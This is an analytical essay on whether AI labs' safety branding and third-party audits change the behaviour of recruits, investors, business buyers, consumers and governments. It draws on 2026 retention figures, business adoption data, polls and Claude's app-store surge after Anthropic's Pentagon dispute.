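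The newest joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has more formal structures behind it than the 2023 commitments. Companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the accord is not limited to AI that surpasses humans.

On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. Until those standards are written, an auditor can describe what a lab does but can't judge whether it meets them.

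One view is that arrangements like this will make safety slogans unnecessary. Few people choose an airline because it promises to employ licensed pilots, since every airline must employ them. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to ABC News that the AI industry should define success the way airlines do, as being on time and not crashing.

The opposite view is that audits could make a safety brand believable for the first time. Suppose observers think a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and a careful lab has a 95% chance of passing an audit. The more often careless labs also pass, the less a pass should raise observers' confidence that the lab is careful.

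| Type of audit | Chance that a careless lab passes | Confidence that a lab is careful after one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 70% | 93% |
| Lenient | 85% | 53% | 58% |

Three passes from a strict auditor would be good evidence, but three from a lenient auditor would barely change what observers should believe. Real audits would be less informative than these invented figures suggest, because an auditor who misses a problem one year may well miss it again the next. Outsiders also need to know how strict the auditor is, which they can't learn from a press release announcing a pass.

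Illinois has gone further than the Accord by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and annual audits begin in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. But developers still hire their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The public will get only a "high-level summary" of each report.

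The larger difficulty is that the auditors will assess whether companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). A lab that promised little could therefore pass more easily than one that set itself demanding rules. For instance, an auditor could hardly fail Anthropic for missing the non-binding goals in its safety roadmap. Companies have until 2028 to decide how much to promise, and the audits give them a reason to promise less.

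Common minimum standards would reduce this problem if the government made them demanding. Labs could then compete by exceeding the minimum and letting auditors publish by how much. A pass-or-fail result would not allow that, because a lab that barely passed would look the same as one that did far better.

A careful lab should want strict audits, since it has less to fear from them than its rivals do. Amodei says that Anthropic supported the Illinois law, and the Center does not include Anthropic or OpenAI in the industry lobby that fought it. This is better evidence of care than signing a joint statement, because the law will bind the companies even if they change their minds. But rich companies can afford auditors more easily than start-ups can, so a large lab might support the law to keep smaller competitors out.

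## Which audiences the framings address and whether they respond

Audits may eventually make labs' safety claims easier to judge, but people already have to decide which lab to work for, invest in, buy from or regulate. If a safety brand works, some of those decisions should change when a lab acts on safety. Many studies track these decisions, but hardly any show that safety was the reason for them. The most useful studies concern Anthropic, which has the best-known safety brand.

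### Researchers and recruits

The labs appeal to researchers in different ways. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promises work without product deadlines. Google DeepMind can point to its record in science, and OpenAI argues that good safety research needs the strongest models. At xAI, Musk has appealed mainly to engineers' wish to win.

Anthropic had the highest staff retention in figures that the venture capital firm SignalFire published in 2025. Of the people it hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire (2025) also found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

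The gap in retention between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is too small to mean much. Researchers may also stay for reasons other than enthusiasm, since Fortune (2025) reported that labs were using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to keep them. The ratios are more striking, but SignalFire itself expected some movement towards Anthropic because it was "the hot new startup". Lab size may also affect the ratios. If one lab has 2,000 engineers, another has 500, and 2% of each lab's engineers move to the other every year, then 40 people go to the small lab and 10 go to the large one, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though neither lab is more attractive.

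*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at 10 companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

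These ratios mostly reflect growth. If two labs each have 1,000 employees and lose 100 a year, their staff are equally likely to leave, but if one lab hires 200 people and the other 1,100, their ratios are 2 and 11. Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind, so Anthropic's ratio would have been much higher than Google DeepMind's even if people were no happier there.

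The reasons people give for leaving are more informative. Five current and former Google DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons that had nothing to do with safety: cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Zeki's founder thought that tighter rules on publishing research had also made the lab less attractive. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were "suddenly" told to build products for Google. SSI's promise should appeal to people with that complaint, but most of those who left in Zeki's data went to companies with many products.

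Meta, which has no safety brand, hired nearly as many of the people who left Google DeepMind as Anthropic did. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that two engineers had joined Meta for each one who left. So a lab can recruit very well with money. According to TechRepublic, Amodei refused to match Meta's highest salaries, which suggests that Anthropic offered something else. That could have been its mission or shares that recruits expected to become extremely valuable.

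Some people have changed labs because of safety. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI over safety concerns and then joined Anthropic. Such cases are better evidence than the ratios because the reason for the move is known, though they don't show how common that reason is.

### Investors

The labs give investors different messages. SSI asks them to wait for superintelligence, Google promises to be both bold and responsible, SpaceX presents truth-seeking as a reason to use Grok, and OpenAI has removed the cap on investors' returns.

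Before Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public, investors were paying close attention to how many businesses used each lab's models, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). In PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), the market research firm explained Anthropic's success by how much work customers get done per dollar. In simplified form, its measure is

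cost per completed task = cost per attempt × expected number of attempts.

Suppose a model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time. It needs two attempts on average, so a finished task costs $2. A model that costs $1.50 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average, so a finished task costs about $1.88, which makes it the better buy. An investor who reasons this way will reward safety when it means reliability, but the calculation leaves out any harm the model does to people who aren't customers.

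Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its training delay, which was the clearest investor reaction to a safety decision, though other news may have contributed. SSI's fundraising shows that some investors will fund its plan, but not how much the word "Safe" matters to them.

### Business customers

A company choosing a supplier wants to know that someone has checked the product. Google and OpenAI both offer that assurance, Google by using the word "responsible" and OpenAI by describing its tests. xAI's promise of fewer refusals is less appealing to a customer such as a bank. SSI has no product to sell to these customers.

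Survey results differ on how much buyers care about safety, and investors in the labs paid for the best-known surveys. Willison (2024) quotes a report by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, on why organizations switch language models. The most common reason was "security and safety considerations" (46%), ahead of price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). That category led by only two points, and it combined safety with security, so a buyer who feared a leak of customer data would have given the same answer as one who feared losing control of AI. Menlo also wrote that some companies had switched to Claude when it became the best model available, which is a matter of capability. In a later Menlo report, companies put performance ahead of price, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think*.

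*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The sample was not random, and the venture capital firm behind the survey, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI. In software development and data analysis, where Anthropic led, executives consistently said they had adopted its models because of rapid gains in capability. In another answer, the 65% who preferred established suppliers when they had the choice cited trust, along with easier integration and purchasing. That preference helps Microsoft, but buyers may trust the company because they have used its software for decades, whatever it says about AI safety.

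The two investors also disagree about which lab is ahead, and each favors the one it has invested in. VentureBeat cites Menlo's estimate that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models and OpenAI had 27%. A few weeks later, Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI's share at about 56%. The firms studied different groups of customers, so both figures may be honest, but readers should be cautious about using either to judge what buyers want.

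Payment records avoid some of these problems. Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, publishes the share of its American business customers that pay for each lab's products. VentureBeat (2026) puts the number of businesses at more than 50,000.

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |

Ramp economist Ara Kharazian argued in *How did Anthropic do it?* that performance alone could not explain Anthropic's growth. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Code and cost less, yet about 70% of first-time buyers choosing between the two companies picked Anthropic. Kharazian suggested that Anthropic had become "cool", partly because people contrasted it with OpenAI after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

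That is the strongest argument for a brand effect among businesses, but products that do equally well on tests can differ in daily use, and PitchBook's explanation doesn't depend on brand. Even if companies were drawn to a cool brand, that wouldn't show they chose it for safety. Companies kept signing up in April despite outages, usage limits and complaints that Claude had got worse, as Kharazian described in Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. This makes it less likely that they were buying safety in the sense of reliability.

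The way Google distributes Gemini also distorts the comparison. Only 4.7% of Ramp's businesses paid for Google's AI in February, but many get Gemini free with Google's office software and would not show up in payment records. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of what buyers think of "responsible" AI.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's focus on safety had given corporate buyers some assurance that its models were less risky than competitors'. VentureBeat likewise argued that companies chose Claude because it was more predictable. Both accounts are plausible, and in both, safety appeals to companies because it protects them.

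### Consumers

American consumers say they want more caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. In a November Pew Research Center survey, 33% of adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interest, the lowest figure for any group Pew asked about, according to *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026).

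This ought to be a good market for a company with a safety brand, but most people know too little about the labs to tell them apart. The polling company Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust each brand "to do the right thing". The table shows the results for March and April 2026, from *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026). Net trust is the share who trust a brand minus the share who don't.

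| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | No opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6 points |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| xAI | About 9% | 11% | 80% | −5.5 |

Anthropic's net trust rose slightly in a year when most AI brands lost some, and xAI's fell the most of the ten brands that Morning Consult compared, which fits the two companies' images. But Gemini's net trust rose much more than Anthropic's, even though Google faced complaints throughout the year about a late safety report. Even among people with an opinion, about 72% trusted Gemini and 65% trusted Anthropic. Familiarity with Google probably explains Gemini's lead better than Google's use of the word "responsible" does.

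The wording also puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, because many people know the product but not the company. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 51% of 1,690 adults had heard of Claude, the same share as for Grok, compared with 90% for ChatGPT and 83% for Gemini. The name matters for OpenAI too, since Americans' net trust in ChatGPT was 18 points, about twice their net trust in OpenAI.

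Other polls give almost opposite results for Anthropic. Axios (2026) reported that it ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible companies in America, while OpenAI ranked 68th. But The Harris Poll, which surveyed 18,523 people, let them rate only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, and the people who know Anthropic may well be the ones who like it. The ranking also reflects little of any effect from Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, because about three-quarters of the survey period came before the government blacklisted the company. According to The Washington Times (2026), Anthropic first appeared in the poll in 2026, so there is no earlier ranking for comparison.

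In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the wording, and TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) gives most of the results. Microsoft's Satya Nadella came first with 35%, followed by Altman with 31%, Musk with 30%, Pichai with 26%, and Amodei, who talks about the dangers of AI more than the others, with 24%. The published figures for trust and distrust add up to 100%, so the poll seems to have counted people who had never heard of Amodei as distrusting him. The two polls treat respondents' unfamiliarity in opposite ways, and Anthropic does well in one and badly in the other.

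Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) helps explain both results. The firm recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between March 23 and April 3. When it asked whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, most didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Several praised Anthropic for its stance on military use and surveillance, while xAI and the data company Palantir drew the most criticism. Opinions of Grok depended largely on what people already thought of Musk. Slingshot later described Anthropic's refusal before asking about AI in war, and the description partly prompted the praise that followed.

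Consumers also use AI that they don't trust. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, although average trust in AI brands had been falling since October 2025. People's most common worries are misinformation (39%) and jobs (38%). Only 20% of the 1,048 adults Morning Consult surveyed in May saw a real risk that AI companies' products would end human civilization, the danger behind SSI's name and much of Anthropic's message.

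### The rush to Claude in February 2026

In one case, many consumers acted within days of a lab's decision about safety. On February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over its limits on how the military could use Claude. The next day, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the surge is a sign that Anthropic's mission may fit its market better than critics had assumed.

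However, Claude was already rising. It ranked 124th on January 28, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). By February 8 it was 42nd, a company spokesperson says in EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*. Between those dates, Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the people who downloaded Claude at the end of February would have done so anyway.

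One could separate the two causes if, for example, a lab released a better model in two countries and three weeks later made a popular decision about safety that the press covered in only one of them.

| New customers per day | Before the new model | After the model, before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with news coverage | 1,000 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| Country without coverage | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

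The decision probably accounts for only half of the lab's 2,000 extra customers per day in the first country, so the lab would be overstating its effect if it claimed that its principles had tripled its business there. Of the 2,000, 600 came before the decision. Another 400 probably came as word of the model spread, because the same increase occurred where nobody had heard about the decision. The remaining 1,000 may not all care about safety. Some will have learned from the news that the product exists, and others will have been looking for a way to leave a rival.

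Nobody has published such a comparison for Claude, but the daily figures suggest that the dispute had a large effect. Claude's American downloads grew by 37% on February 27 and by 51% the next day, roughly doubling in two days. A model released about three weeks earlier can't easily explain such a sudden jump. On February 28, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT almost quadrupled.

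Much of this may have come from anger at OpenAI rather than admiration for Anthropic. Gemini downloads also rose by 9%, compared with a usual daily increase of 2%, even though a year earlier Google had dropped its pledge not to build weapons. Despite the uninstalls, ChatGPT's daily American users were down only 2% from the week before, and its mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's.

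Some of the gains lasted. 9to5Mac described Claude's time at the top of the store as brief, but The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported in June that Claude's paying consumers had increased by roughly 75% since January, based on card payments by about 28 million Americans. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* credits new products and viral marketing as well as the dispute.

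So the surge supports a narrower claim than the one in *Pathways to AGI*. Refusing certain military uses won Anthropic customers, at least for a while, during a front-page dispute. This doesn't show that the same people would pay for better protection against losing control of AI. A better test would offer people the same model at the same price, randomly vary what they read about the lab's safety work, and see who buys it.

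### Governments

Governments include two audiences, officials who regulate AI and officials who buy it. OpenAI's guide for lawmakers is meant for the regulators, Google's argument about democracies suits both groups, and Musk's talk of truth-seeking matches the federal order on buying AI.

The American government, as a buyer, punished Anthropic for limiting how Claude could be used. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the Pentagon formally labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks. OpenAI got the work, although it said it had secured the same safeguards Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto, so we can infer little from its response about how it would treat a lab that was only strict about testing.

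Regulators have been more receptive. Several AI laws build on the labs' safety frameworks, though lawmakers may have borrowed them for convenience rather than out of trust in the labs. Voter support for regulation also gives politicians a reason to act even if they don't believe the labs' messages. In the CNBC poll, 40% of young adults wanted the federal government to set rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent body of experts, and 8% opposed regulation.

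### Messages that reach the wrong audience

A lab can't control which audiences hear its statements. AI executives who predict large job losses may be trying to get lawmakers to prepare, but Axios reported that these predictions are adding to the public's anxiety. When Slingshot read people one such warning, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, 48% responded with fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers.

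Warnings about an AI lab or its models do not necessarily drive away buyers. In the month after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk, the share of Ramp's businesses paying for Anthropic's products grew from 24.4% to 30.6%. In Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, Kharazian concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". In September, demand for GPT-6 Astra strained OpenAI's capacity soon after the company had warned about the model's hacking ability. Buyers may take a warning about what a model can do as proof that it is good. If so, labs have a commercial reason to issue such warnings, which makes a warning weaker evidence that the lab is concerned.

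xAI has the opposite problem. Grok has a large audience among consumers, while fewer than 2% of Ramp's businesses were paying xAI in February. It would be natural to conclude that "spicy" answers attract users and deter companies. But much of the consumer audience comes with X, and companies may simply prefer the stronger models of xAI's rivals. Its share of businesses also held steady in February, a few weeks after the scandal over sexualized images. Either companies didn't mind, or the ones that would have minded had never been customers.

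At Google, the interests of researchers and shareholders conflict. In 2025 the company introduced a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, to stop competitors from using its work. These changes protect shareholders' investment, but they also made it harder for researchers to publish studies that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. Openness had helped attract scientists to the company. SSI is far more secretive, but its recruits know that when they join.

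The table pairs each lab with each audience. "Stated" means the lab has named the audience or addressed it directly. "Inferred" means the lab's conduct, or where it published its message, suggests that audience. "Measured" means someone recorded a reaction soon after the lab did something related to safety, even if other causes contributed. SSI's fundraising doesn't count as measured because there is no earlier period to compare it with. Hiring figures that nobody has tied to a particular decision don't count either. An empty cell means there is no evidence specific to the lab's safety message.

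| Lab | Recruits | Investors | Business customers | Consumers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stated | Measured: shares rose after the training delay | Measured: adoption rose after the Pentagon's designation | Measured: downloads rose after it refused the Pentagon's terms | Measured: the Pentagon dropped Claude |
| OpenAI | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Measured: uninstalls rose after its Pentagon deal | Stated |
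| Google DeepMind | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Stated | Stated |
| SSI | Stated | Stated | | | |
| xAI | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Measured: bans and lawsuits followed the image scandal |
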